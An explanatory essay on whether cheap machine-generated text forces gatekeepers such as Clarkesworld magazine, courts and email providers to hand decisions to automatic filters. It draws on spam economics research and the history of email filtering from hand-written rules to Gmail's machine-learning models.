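# Does machine-generated spam, fraud and manipulation force institutions to let AI filters decide?

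## What does it mean to hand judgment to a filter?

An automatic filter is a program that scores each incoming item and then blocks, sorts or ranks it by that score. Mail providers have used such filters against spam for about thirty years. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made fluent text nearly free, many more institutions have had to consider using them, including magazines, employers, courts and benefit offices. All of these are gatekeepers, meaning people or bodies that decide which incoming messages, submissions or claims get attention. A sender is anyone who puts material into a gatekeeper's channel, honestly or not. Delegation means letting a filter's output settle a case that a person used to settle. It is an open question whether cheap machine text forces gatekeepers to delegate, and whether anyone can still check the results afterwards.

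### Clarkesworld

The American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld faced the problem early, and its editor, Neil Clarke, has written about it in detail. The magazine started in 2006 and had published 241 issues by October 2026, according to Andrew Liptak (2026) in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*. It pays 12 cents a word and takes stories from anyone through a simple online form. It usually receives about 1,100 stories a month, according to the novelist Sue Burke (2024) in *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers*.

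For years, Clarke had caught only the occasional plagiarist at Clarkesworld. Late in 2022 the number of cases jumped. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) reports that by the middle of February 2023, 38% of that month's submissions had ended in a ban. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he closed the submission form. He told the New York Times that he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones in a few weeks, figures repeated in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). The number of legitimate stories was about normal, and Clarke later wrote that the ratio of signal to noise had broken the process.

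Clarke thought commercial software for detecting machine-generated text was too expensive for any short fiction magazine, and prone both to flagging human writing and to missing machine text. He also noticed that one company selling detection software sold authors a tool for evading detection. He also rejected submission fees, because science fiction has a strong custom that money flows towards the author, and because he expected scammers to pay with stolen cards.

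The form reopened in mid-March 2023. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That is 1,233 a month, about 130 more than in 2024. The number of stories he suspected of machine help or machine translation, but not surely enough to ban anyone, also rose by about 130 a month, so these stories account for roughly the whole increase.

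In a May 2025 post, Clarke described how the sorting works. A program he wrote checks every story and moves the doubtful ones into a separate queue, which only he reads. "I would never trust an algorithm to make a final assessment," he wrote. If he thinks the program sorted a story wrongly, he returns it to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these. Such a story is delayed by a few hours to a couple of weeks. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer attention next time. He keeps the program's checks secret so that spammers cannot work around them, and he changes them regularly.

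The arrangement saves no labour overall. Clarke calls it a pressure valve. His first readers get a cleaner pile, and he gets a lot of extra work. He says it has got the magazine through surges much worse than the one that shut it, but he is reporting on his own system. He can count the honest stories he rescues from the doubtful queue but not the ones he misjudges there, and some machine-written stories have presumably gone through the main queue unnoticed.

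### What effort used to do

Clarkesworld could manage without a filter for sixteen years because writing a story, even a bad one, took time. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, collects evidence up to August 2026 on 50 kinds of interaction that had the same protection, including letters to elected officials, patent applications, insurance claims and peer reviews. He argues that AI has cut the sender's effort to almost nothing in each of them. One firm in his list cut the time it took to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. Recipients still need about as long as before to read and answer properly.

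Friction of this kind kept volume down and also carried information. A job applicant who had plainly tailored a letter to the post probably wanted it, so an employer could learn something from the letter before reading it closely. A feature that is informative because it takes effort to produce is called a costly signal. The evidence Narayanan rates highest is a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on the jobs site Freelancer.com. Applicants who used the AI tool got 51% more callbacks, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%. Employers turned to the applicants' work history instead. This matters for the argument because checking a harder-to-fake fact about the sender does not require a machine that judges prose.

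The old arrangement was neither fair nor open. Sam Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, points out that governments made procedures hard to use, often on purpose, and so rationed demand without refusing anyone. Tedious forms put off people with little money, little time or poor command of the official language, and no official had to give them a reason. Any complaint that filters are opaque has to compare them with that system.

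### The claim, step by step

In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on the site Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders treat Clarkesworld as one example of a general pattern. Systems that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume are failing, and some institutions have responded by using AI to screen job applicants, do triage in courts and help peer reviewers. Schneier and Sanders call the resulting contests "no-win" arms races, with "rapid, adversarial iteration to apply a common technology to opposing purposes". They think the defenders' AI will never gain a permanent advantage.

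Schneier and Sanders do not think every such contest is a loss. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to polish a letter or a CV, and well-funded researchers could pay for help with their English. AI gives the same help to everybody. Schneier and Sanders object to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending a thousand letters in the names of a thousand citizens, or a candidate having a machine sit the interview. A filter that removed all machine-assisted text would therefore also remove a good deal that a gatekeeper ought to want.

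"No-win" also says less than it seems to. Clarke told Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci fi* that he expected to live like people who work on spam filters or card fraud, who never beat the problem and find ways to carry on. A contest with no final winner may still leave the gatekeeper in charge. To get from an endless contest to a loss of human control takes a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

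1. Producing a plausible submission becomes cheap.
2. Volume outgrows review capacity, the number of items the gatekeeper's staff can read properly in a given time.
3. The gatekeeper adopts a filter.
4. Senders change what they send so as to get past it.
5. The gatekeeper makes the filter more complicated and keeps its workings secret.
6. People can no longer check what it does.

The claim that the flood *forces* institutions to delegate is true only if every step holds, and each can fail. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the widest evidence on the early steps. It narrows 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries to 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their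 caseload in 2025, with some letters running to more than 4,000 pages. The paper includes only surges that somebody publicly blamed on AI, so its figures cannot show how common such surges are. The strain so far has been moderate, and a few of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

The same dataset gives weaker support for the third step. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. They brought in AI tools in 21 cases, added friction such as fees or access limits in 14, and made small changes to the design of the service in 13. AI tools were the most common of these responses and appeared in nearly half of the cases where a government responded, but the great majority of them handled only a single stage of the work. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments facing a sudden surge will mostly add friction, since it is the quickest response to deploy. Burke found that literary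 magazines had generally escaped the onslaught if they charged about $3 a story, opened for short periods or accepted only paper submissions.

The later steps aren't automatic either. As far as the editors could tell, many of the people who flooded Clarkesworld with stories had pasted its guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result. Senders that careless may never learn to evade a filter. But Clarke reports that the patterns keep shifting and that partly generated stories are replacing wholly generated ones. A filter needs secrecy only if knowing its test would help senders game it, so a limit of one tax return per citizen per year can be public.

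### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of filter

A filter's score is an estimate of how likely an item is to be unwanted, or how good it is. The gatekeeper picks a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Suppose a filter scored Clarkesworld's 700 human-written and 500 machine-written stories, and a threshold of 80 out of 100 caught 450 of the machine-written ones and 7 of the human ones (these results are invented). The 7 are false positives, legitimate material that the filter blocks or delays. The 50 machine-written stories it missed are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 60 might catch 490 machine-written stories and 70 human ones. If the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Somebody has to decide how many honest senders to inconvenience for each unwanted item caught, which is a value judgment even when a program does all the scoring.

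How much a false positive matters depends on what happens next. At Clarkesworld it usually delays a writer by a few days, but in a benefits office it could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Filters also differ in what they estimate. An AI detector estimates whether a machine produced the material, while an AI judge estimates whether it is good, true or acceptable, whoever or whatever produced it. Clarke's program is mostly a detector, and so are the tools in Brazil that look for fake medical certificates. Software that scores stories for originality and fit, which Schneier and Sanders think some publishers may come to use, would be a judge.

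A detector tries to determine whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and someone could in principle check its answer, for example by asking the author for drafts. But Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling the two apart, and the distinction itself becomes unclear when a person writes a story and a machine translates it. An AI judge avoids this problem because it scores a story regardless of who or what wrote it. However, it takes over much more of the gatekeeper's job, and its mistakes are harder to identify. Two good editors can disagree about a story without either being wrong, so there may be no correct answer to check its score against.

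### Degrees of delegation

The mildest form of delegation is to let a filter rank submissions while a person still reads all of them. Burke describes Clarkesworld's system this way, with stories that are probably machine-written going to the end of the line. But when the person doesn't have time to read everything, ranking amounts to rejection, even if nobody set the software to reject anyone. An employer with 1,000 applications and time to read 200 has in effect rejected the bottom 800.

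Flagging goes a little further. The filter marks an item as doubtful, and a person sees the mark before deciding. Clarke's separate queue works like this too, and his 2026 post shows some of the pressure on the person deciding. When he can't decide whether a suspicious story is machine-written, he is happy to reject it, since looking into each one would take too long. He says none of these stories had a chance of reaching the second round, which is easy to believe, since only 179 of the year's 14,805 submissions did. Still, a writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's gets a rejection and a mark against future work, and cannot find out why.

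A gatekeeper can also let the filter block items, as long as it tells the sender and allows an appeal. Staff then review only the appealed cases. This is a safeguard if senders have the time and confidence to object and there are enough staff to hear them. But appeals are also text, which takes little effort to produce, so they can flood the appeals desk just as other messages flood the original channel. Schmitz and colleagues note that people in the German social courts now contest refusals more often because it has become easy, with no sign that they win more often.

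At the extreme, a filter blocks messages without telling the sender. The sender cannot tell whether the message was blocked or the recipient is busy, so false positives produce few complaints, and the gatekeeper's records make the filter look better than it is. Much email filtering works this way.

### Three meanings of lost oversight

People who worry that humans will lose oversight of filters can mean that nobody reads the case, that nobody can explain the decision, or that nobody can change the rule. Any one of these can happen without the others. A flat cap on submissions turns people away without anyone reading what they wrote, yet anyone can explain the cap and the gatekeeper can lift it at any time. A caseworker may read every file that a scoring program has marked, and so satisfy a law that requires a human decision, but have no idea why the program marked them. The inability to explain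 a decision is usually called opacity, which means that the people affected, or the gatekeeper itself, cannot find out why the filter gave the result it did.

Clarke still has all three at Clarkesworld. He reads the doubtful stories, and he wrote the program and changes it when it makes mistakes. A writer whose story is rejected is worse off, because an explanation would help the next spammer as much as it helped the writer. An institution can therefore start keeping its filter's reasons secret from senders long before it loses control of the filter itself, and anyone who treats the two as one event will date the loss of oversight too early.

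The ability to change the rule gets the least attention, perhaps because it seems administrative. It depends heavily on who owns the filter. Clarke can rewrite his in an evening because he develops the magazine's submission software himself. A court or council that buys a filter may only be able to adjust a threshold. Schmitz and colleagues list that kind of dependence on a supplier among the risks of putting AI agents into government work. Such a body could keep reading cases and get an explanation for each score, and still be unable to stop the filter from repeating a mistake.

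## Why did email spam pay?

A spammer could write one advertisement and have a program send it to millions of addresses, so email never had the protection that Clarkesworld lost in 2023. Spam therefore flooded email long before language models could write, and researchers have measured what the spammers gained.

### The break-even rule

A spammer pays for every message but earns money only when somebody buys. Sending pays as long as

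pass rate × response rate × profit per sale > cost per message

The pass rate is the share of unwanted messages that get past the filter, and the response rate is the share of those that lead to a sale. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives the same rule but combines the two rates into a "conversion rate", the number of sales per message sent. The rule leaves out the time other recipients spend deleting the message, because that time doesn't reduce the sender's profit.

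*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, estimates how many sales a spammer needed to break even. Many spammers sent their mail through a botnet, a network of computers that malicious software has taken over. Renting one in bulk cost about $30 per million messages. If each sale brings in $50 of profit, the spammer breaks even with one sale per 1.7 million messages. If filters stop 99% of the messages, about one in 17,000 of those that get through has to produce a sale.

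The table below applies the same $50 profit to other kinds of advertising. The postal costs come from Kanich and colleagues, and the other rows follow from Rao and Reiley's break-even rates.

| Channel | Cost per million messages | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Postal mail, expensive | $1,000,000 | 1 sale in 50 |
| Postal mail, cheap | $250,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Premium online display ads | $5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
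| Standard online display ads | $1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Spam at retail prices | $100 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Spam through a botnet rented in bulk | $30 | 1 in 1.7 million |

Telemarketing is closer in cost to postal mail than to spam, because a person has to make each call. If a caller costs $15 an hour and makes 30 calls in that time, and each sale earns $50 before wages (invented figures), the business needs a sale every 100 calls to break even.

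Some spammers paid more than the bulk rate. Gizmodo reported that the operators of the Cutwail botnet typically charged between $100 and $500 per million messages. At $500, a spammer needs one sale per 100,000 messages to break even, so even at that price spam could be 500 times less persuasive than the cheapest postal advertising without losing money.

### What the Storm botnet earned

Before 2008 there was no well-documented measurement of how often spam led to a sale. An IBM employee had told the press that one botnet, Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day", but nobody could check the claim. Kanich and colleagues, at Berkeley and San Diego, measured the rate by taking over a small part of Storm.

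Storm's owners ran a few master servers, which sent instructions to the infected machines. Some of these machines, called proxies, passed the instructions on to others, called workers, which sent the spam. The researchers infected machines of their own so that eight of them became proxies. They changed the instructions passing through these proxies so that the links in the spam led to websites they controlled. One was a close copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, and the site never asked for card details. The experiment added no spam, because the workers would have sent the same spam to the same people anyway.

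Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers received orders to send 347,590,389 pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, all but one for male-enhancement products. The purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

That is one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages sent, or one per 3 million that a mail server accepted. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Rao and Reiley's paper, mistakenly gives the second figure as the rate per message sent, which makes the spam look four times as effective as it was.

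This campaign should have lost money at Rao and Reiley's prices. It brought in $7.86 per million messages, and the spammer would normally have kept about half of that, with the rest going to the pharmacy. The spammer would have paid $30 to send those million messages and earned less than $4. Kanich and colleagues, who used a retail price of $80 per million, calculated that delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worth buying.

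The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. Its target addresses were spread across mail providers in nearly the same proportions as those in Storm's campaigns to infect new machines, which only the owners had reason to run. An extra million messages cost the owners almost nothing, and the researchers guessed that their main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. The infection campaigns used emails disguised as greeting cards and April Fool jokes, which persuaded 541 people to run a program that would have infected their computers if the researchers had not replaced it with a harmless one.

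The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm. Scaling up, they estimated that the pharmacy campaign took in $9,500 on an active day, or about $3.5 million if it ran all year. Because the estimate rests on just 28 purchases, the true purchase rate could easily be a third lower or almost 50% higher, and some of those 28 shoppers might never have completed payment. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rate to other spam. The Wall Street Journal's 2003 investigation of a spammer in Buffalo, New York, found about one sale per 2,800 messages for a herbal stimulant, a rate thousands of times higher than Storm's.

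Gmail delivered only about one in 15,000 of Storm's pharmacy messages to the researchers' test inboxes, and Hotmail delivered none, but many smaller mail systems appeared to have no effective protection. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. The researchers attributed this mostly to factors such as filtering quality, not to differences in what people wanted to buy. A spammer could probably make enough money from users of poorly defended mail systems even if the well-defended providers blocked almost every message.

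### Counting the orders

In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues used sellers' order numbers to measure more of the trade. Most online shop software numbers orders in sequence. Someone who places order 1,000 on a Monday and order 1,500 a week later knows that other customers placed 499 orders in between.

The team made 156 purchases from ten sellers over three weeks in early 2011, using a different prepaid card and email address for each purchase. Each seller was an affiliate programme that ran the shops, took the payments, shipped the goods, and paid outside advertisers a commission on the sales they brought in. The researchers also found 122 older order numbers on a forum where one programme's advertisers were complaining about late commissions. They estimated that seven pharmacy programmes received more than 82,000 orders a month and three sellers of counterfeit software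 more than 37,000.

These order counts are upper limits, because the shops assigned an order number before checking that the customer's card worked. They also include customers who came through search engines and forum posts, so they overstate the orders that came from email alone. At Storm's average of nearly $100 an order, the seven pharmacies together would have taken in a little under $100 million a year.

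Surveys had suggested far more customers. In a 2004 poll for the software industry, 13% of respondents said they had bought drugs advertised by spam, which would have meant more than 30 million customers in the United States alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with about a million orders a year worldwide, even allowing for the sellers the study left out.

### Twenty billion dollars of other people's time

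Rao and Reiley estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, about 100 times as much. However, *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes a passage from the article that gives $20 billion as the worldwide cost, so it is unclear whose losses the figure covers.

Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by the economist Joshua Gans, explains how they built the estimate. About $14 billion a year is the value of the time people spend on spam that gets past the filters, at five seconds a message and $25 an hour. Another $6.5 billion is what businesses spend on anti-spam technology. Five seconds at that wage is worth about 3.5 cents, so the $14 billion implies that roughly 1.1 billion spam messages reach readers each day.

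The total depends heavily on the five-second figure. Gans asked around and concluded that one second was more realistic, which cuts the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion and the total to $9.3 billion. A few seconds saved here and there are also probably not worth a full wage, since few people would spend them working. Gans adds that some of the technology spending is income for security companies, and so not a pure loss to society.

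Rao told Marketplace that the hassle of spam includes legitimate messages that filters wrongly remove (Wood, 2012, *The surprising economics of spam*). But the two sums Gans lists already account for the whole $20 billion, which leaves no separate amount for lost mail. Omitting these false positives understates the cost of filtering.

The revenue figure is also uncertain. Hern and Gans both put it at about $300 million. With that figure and Gans's lower cost estimate, spam still costs about $30 for every dollar of revenue. According to Hern's account of the article, car theft costs society about $10 for every dollar the thieves make.

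Because of this imbalance, receivers could sensibly spend far more on defence than senders earned. A mail provider deciding what to pay for a filter considers what spam costs its users, not what the spammer earns. At $30 per million, a message costs the sender three thousandths of a cent. If the reader spends five seconds looking at it, that time is worth over 1,000 times as much, or over 200 times as much if Gans is right that it takes one second.

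Rao and Reiley estimate that without anti-spam technology users would get 100 times as much spam and lose over $1 trillion a year. They don't mean this literally, because people would give up on email first. Gans goes further and treats the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of letting strangers write to anyone, and he isn't sure it's worth paying.

### Cutting off the money

Defenders could spend that money on measures other than judging messages, such as attacking the botnets. When Microsoft and others shut down Rustock, the largest botnet on record, in March 2011, spam worldwide fell by about a third, according to Rao and Reiley, as quoted by Conversable Economist.

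But botnets often recovered. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, examined 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet that had survived disruptions in 2008, 2009 and 2010. Within about 18 hours of coming online, 90% of its infected machines were on a blocklist, a shared list of machines or links that mail servers use to refuse messages. Cutwail kept going by using new machines. According to its records, it tried to send 1.7 trillion messages, and mail servers accepted 30% of them.

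The sellers found it harder to do without a bank. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright (2011) examined everything a spam business needed to make money, from web addresses to payment and shipping. The study covered 969 million spam messages, according to slides by Kanich and colleagues, several of whom worked on it. The researchers identified the shops behind the messages, bought from them and found that a few banks handled most of the payments. One bank in Azerbaijan processed over 60% of these test purchases, according to the project page at ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, but its share of all spam sales may have been different.

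A seller that takes cards needs a bank willing to deal with it and has to follow the card processors' rules. According to CircleID (2012), a processor will drop a merchant with too many cancellations or refused payments, so the pharmacies had to look after their customers. Rao and Reiley proposed adding legal pressure on domestic banks that process payments from foreign banks known to work for spammers.

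Another proposal, from their colleague Randall Lewis, was to place fake orders with the shops. Real orders were so rare that a modest number of fake ones would have outnumbered them, and the refused payments would have annoyed the banks. The danger was that someone would flood an honest shop with fake orders by mistake. Gans had earlier suggested something similar to Yahoo and Google, and learned that it would probably be illegal under American law.

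Payment pressure is much easier to check than a spam score. A test purchase shows what the shop sells and who takes the money, and a bank that closes an account can say which account and why. None of this requires reading anyone's mail or guessing whether a message is wanted.

Payment pressure only works on spam that sells something. Of the Cutwail campaigns whose content Stone-Gross and colleagues identified, 16 were phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, six spread malicious software, and only two advertised drugs. It is also hard to say how much payment pressure reduced spam, because companies were shutting down botnets in the same years. Rao and Reiley warn that proposals of this kind tend to underestimate how well spammers adapt.

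Mail providers had a stronger incentive to invest in filters, even if going after the banks would have been cheaper for everyone. If a provider helped to close a seller's bank account, its competitors' users gained as much as its own. A better filter, by contrast, protected the provider's own users and gave other people a reason to switch to that provider.

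## How did automatic filters take over email?

Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998. *Spam Filter Analysis* (Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen, 2004) put it at 40% by the end of 2002 and more than 50% by the middle of 2003. By 2007 it was as much as 80%. Recipients had sorted their mail themselves with the delete key. Nobody at a mail provider had ever read the incoming mail, so providers had no human readers to replace with machines. The sorting passed in stages from recipients to other people and the programs they ran, and spammers adapted at nearly every stage.

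### Rules and blocklists

The earliest filters were lists of rules written by hand. A mail administrator who noticed that a lot of spam contained the word "free", for example, might tell a program to discard messages with that word in the subject line. Anyone who read the rule could see why a message had been discarded. Spammers could usually guess the rules and evade them by changing how words were spelled, such as by writing "Freee" or replacing the letter O with a zero, until the administrator added another rule.

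Blocklists filter mail by the numerical internet address of the sending machine and ignore the text. The address is much harder to disguise than wording, and a mail server can use it to refuse a connection before receiving any of the message. This took little computing power, and it let whoever kept the list decide which mail was refused.

Spammers responded by relaying mail through other people's badly configured servers, and later through infected home computers. Some bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before the lists updated. Attackers also flooded the lists' sites with traffic to knock them offline. The lists harmed honest senders too. A company that inherited an address from a spammer, or shared one, could have all its mail blocked at once.

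### Counting words

In 2002 a new group of filters dropped the hand-written rules. *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), described the simplest version. The user sorts old mail into spam and legitimate mail, and a program counts how often each word appears in the two piles. Suppose there are 1,000 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The figures for "cash" below are Graham's, and the other two rows are invented.

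| Word | In 1,000 spam messages | In 500 legitimate messages | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 200 (20%) | 3 (0.6%) | 0.971 |
| click | 150 (15%) | 15 (3%) | 0.833 |
| Marta (a friend) | 1 (0.1%) | 50 (10%) | 0.010 |

The spam probability of a word is its rate in spam divided by the sum of its two rates, so for "cash" it is 20 / (20 + 0.6). To score a whole message, the program combines the probabilities of its words:

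score = p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

Graham's filter scored each message using the fifteen words with spam probabilities furthest from 0.5, and treated any message that scored above 0.9 as spam. A message with "cash" and "click" scores 0.994, but if it also mentions "Marta", the score falls to 0.625 and the filter lets it through.

The method is called naive Bayes, after Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, although "cash" and "click" probably often appear together. Graham's formula also starts from even odds that a message is spam. The version in Garcia and colleagues' paper includes the base rate, the share of incoming mail that is spam. If 80% of mail is spam, the odds start at four to one, and the message that mentions Marta scores 0.87, just under the threshold.

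This kind of filter left the decision with the user, whose own mail supplied the word counts. Graham, a programmer reporting only on his own mail, received about 45 spam messages a day and saw roughly one a week in his inbox, so his filter caught about 99.7% of the spam. Users could check the filter's reasoning as well as its results, and Graham suggested listing some of the incriminating words beside the subject line of each discarded message.

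Spammers tried padding their messages with random dictionary words or paragraphs from the news. Graham expected this to fail because his filter judged each message only by the fifteen words that pointed most strongly to spam or to legitimate mail, which excluded neutral words. The most innocent words, such as the names of friends, are different for every user, so a spammer cannot know them.

That protection depended on users training their own filters, and Graham doubted that the people who responded to spam would bother. He estimated that as few as 15 people per million responded, and thought spammers would keep mailing everybody as long as those 15 could see the messages. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to start everyone off with a filter trained on all their users' mail. This would help users who didn't train their own, but it would also give spammers a single filter to study.

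Graham hoped that filters would end spam by making it unprofitable. One spammer charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, and Graham estimated that if filters cut responses by a factor of 100, the service would be worth only $220. But sending also got cheaper, and a few years later the Storm botnet kept operating with a response rate nearly 200 times lower than Graham's figure of 15 per million.

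### Twenty people, then a hundred thousand

Garcia and colleagues tested several filters on simulated mail because real mail was private. Word-counting filters did best when each user ran their own. A filter that added up points for many features of a message did better on a provider's server, which handles mail for people with very different correspondence. Large providers could also improve a shared filter by asking their users.

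In 1997, researchers at Microsoft started work on filters that learn from examples. Twenty people labelled their own email by hand to train the first one the company shipped, and Microsoft then didn't update it for many months. Words like "sex", "free" and "money" were good indicators of spam for quite a while. Once such filters were common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. By 2007 Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message they had received was spam or good mail. Its engineers could train a filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

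These filters gave every word a weight and adjusted tens or hundreds of thousands of weights together. They let through half as much spam as naive Bayes. An engineer could still look up the weight for "mortgage", but no one had chosen it, and it made sense only alongside the others.

Hotmail's records show that spammers reacted by dropping a disguise that was easy to catch and making more use of one that could be harder to spot. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail hid words by replacing letters with the numerical codes that web pages use for characters, which a mail program displays as ordinary text. This was easy to catch, because honest senders almost never encode a plain letter "e", and by 2004 it had disappeared. Another trick was to break up a word with invisible formatting tags, which can be done in many ways, some of them hard to spot. Its share of spam rose from 7% in 2003 to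 15% in 2004.

Spammers also opened Hotmail accounts to test the filters. They sent themselves messages until one got through, then mailed that one in bulk. Some filtering techniques that had worked well on years of stored mail stopped working within a week of Hotmail deploying them.

Whether spam became harder to filter over time is less clear. When researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the filters' performance. But filters trained on the latest spam did much better than filters only a few weeks out of date. Spammers rotating through a limited set of tricks would explain both results. Providers would then have to keep retraining their filters, but wouldn't necessarily need more complicated ones every year. These results are evidence against the idea that an endless contest with spammers must make filters ever more opaque.

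User reports could be manipulated because few people made them. Rao and Reiley, who both worked at Yahoo, found that only 6% of a sample of its mail users ever marked a message as spam, so a small minority helped decide what everyone else received. Spammers exploited this by using accounts they controlled to vote that their own messages were "not spam". Hotmail's panel was probably harder to rig, because Hotmail asked for the votes and a spammer could not choose which messages to vote on.

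### Judging the sender

Email providers blocked most spam without analysing its text. In 2011, according to Rao and Reiley, Yahoo refused 80% of incoming mail based on the sending server's address alone, which left only a fifth to be judged by its text. This matters for any comparison with magazines or courts, because the best-known success of automatic filtering came mostly from recognising bad senders.

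To trust good senders in the same way, a provider has to know who they are, but email let anyone put any name in the "From" line. Cryptographic signatures for individuals had existed for years but were too awkward to catch on. Proposals for postage, computing puzzles and automatic requests for confirmation also struggled to gain adoption. Engineers had more success identifying only the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

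Mail servers now authenticate senders mainly through three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a published key. DMARC requires the domain verified by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

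Authentication doesn't show that a message is wanted. When Microsoft and others introduced Sender ID, an early relative of SPF, in 2004, spammers adopted it faster than honest senders did. They registered new domains and correctly authenticated their mail as coming from those domains. Authentication becomes useful later, when a provider can attach a reputation to a domain that no other sender can use. Adoption has been steady but incomplete. A scan of 12 million domains in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of them.

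The largest providers eventually made the standards compulsory for bulk senders. From February 2024, Google required senders of 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use all three standards and to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, according to DigiCert's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages*. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025, and BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that the company would return failing messages with an error, when it might previously have put them in the junk folder. Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules in November 2025.

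Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also tells bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%. On a mailing of 5,000, 0.3% is 15 complaints. A domain that crosses the 5,000 mark once permanently counts as a bulk sender.

Google publishes these requirements, and when it rejects a message for breaking one, it returns a code identifying the problem. A sender who meets them all must still pass filters whose workings Google does not publish.

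The rules changed what senders do. Neil Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, wrote that unauthenticated mail reaching Gmail users had fallen by 75% after a milder requirement in 2022. Google later reported a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures. But both reductions cover only unauthenticated messages, so a spammer who configures a domain properly is no longer counted, even if they send just as much spam.

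### Gmail's models

Google has added successive kinds of machine learning to filter the mail that remains. In 2015 it applied neural networks, which learn their own features from examples, to Gmail spam. In 2019 it introduced models that blocked another 100 million messages a day, according to TechRadar's *Google blocked 100m spam Gmail messages using AI*. These models caught text hidden in images and small amounts of spam from new domains mixed in with legitimate traffic.

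TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail* explains that a later model, RETVec, compares characters by their appearance, so it treats a foreign letter or symbol that looks like an "o" as an "o". Spammers were still using a version of the spelling trick that Graham described in 2002. RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by nearly 20%, according to Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*.

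*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Andy Wen, 2024) described two more defences that Google had added. The first, a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware, blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. The second is a model that supervises the other defences, using hundreds of signals about a risky message to decide what to do with it. Users still supply the reports, but a model now does much of the reviewing.

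Google's headline figure barely changed over this period. Kumaran and Wen both wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and Google made the same claim in 2022. A filter that already blocks 99.9% of spam cannot block 20% more of the same spam, so either the 99.9% and 20% figures must measure different things or the amount of spam must have grown. Kumaran also wrote that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If those are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through each day, or one every five or six months for each of the 2.5 billion users Wen mentions.

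Many Gmail users would find that figure hard to believe. Google can count only the missed spam it finds out about, and if its users are like Yahoo's, most never report any. Google may also leave out advertising that people merely dislike. The filters are clearly very good, but the figure's last decimal place deserves little trust.

It is also uncertain how much spam there is now. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, reported that spam, including scams, phishing and malware, made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. That is well below the 80% reported for 2007, but the two figures come from different observers. The share also depends on whether the observer counts messages that servers rejected before delivery.

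### Why the big providers got bigger

A good filter is expensive to build, but extending it to another mailbox costs little. It also improves as it protects more mailboxes. A small company's server might have received only three messages from a spam campaign, too few to show a pattern, while Hotmail could detect the same campaign across thousands of accounts and update its filter for all its users. Large providers attracted more tailored attacks, but they could also afford staff to deal with them.

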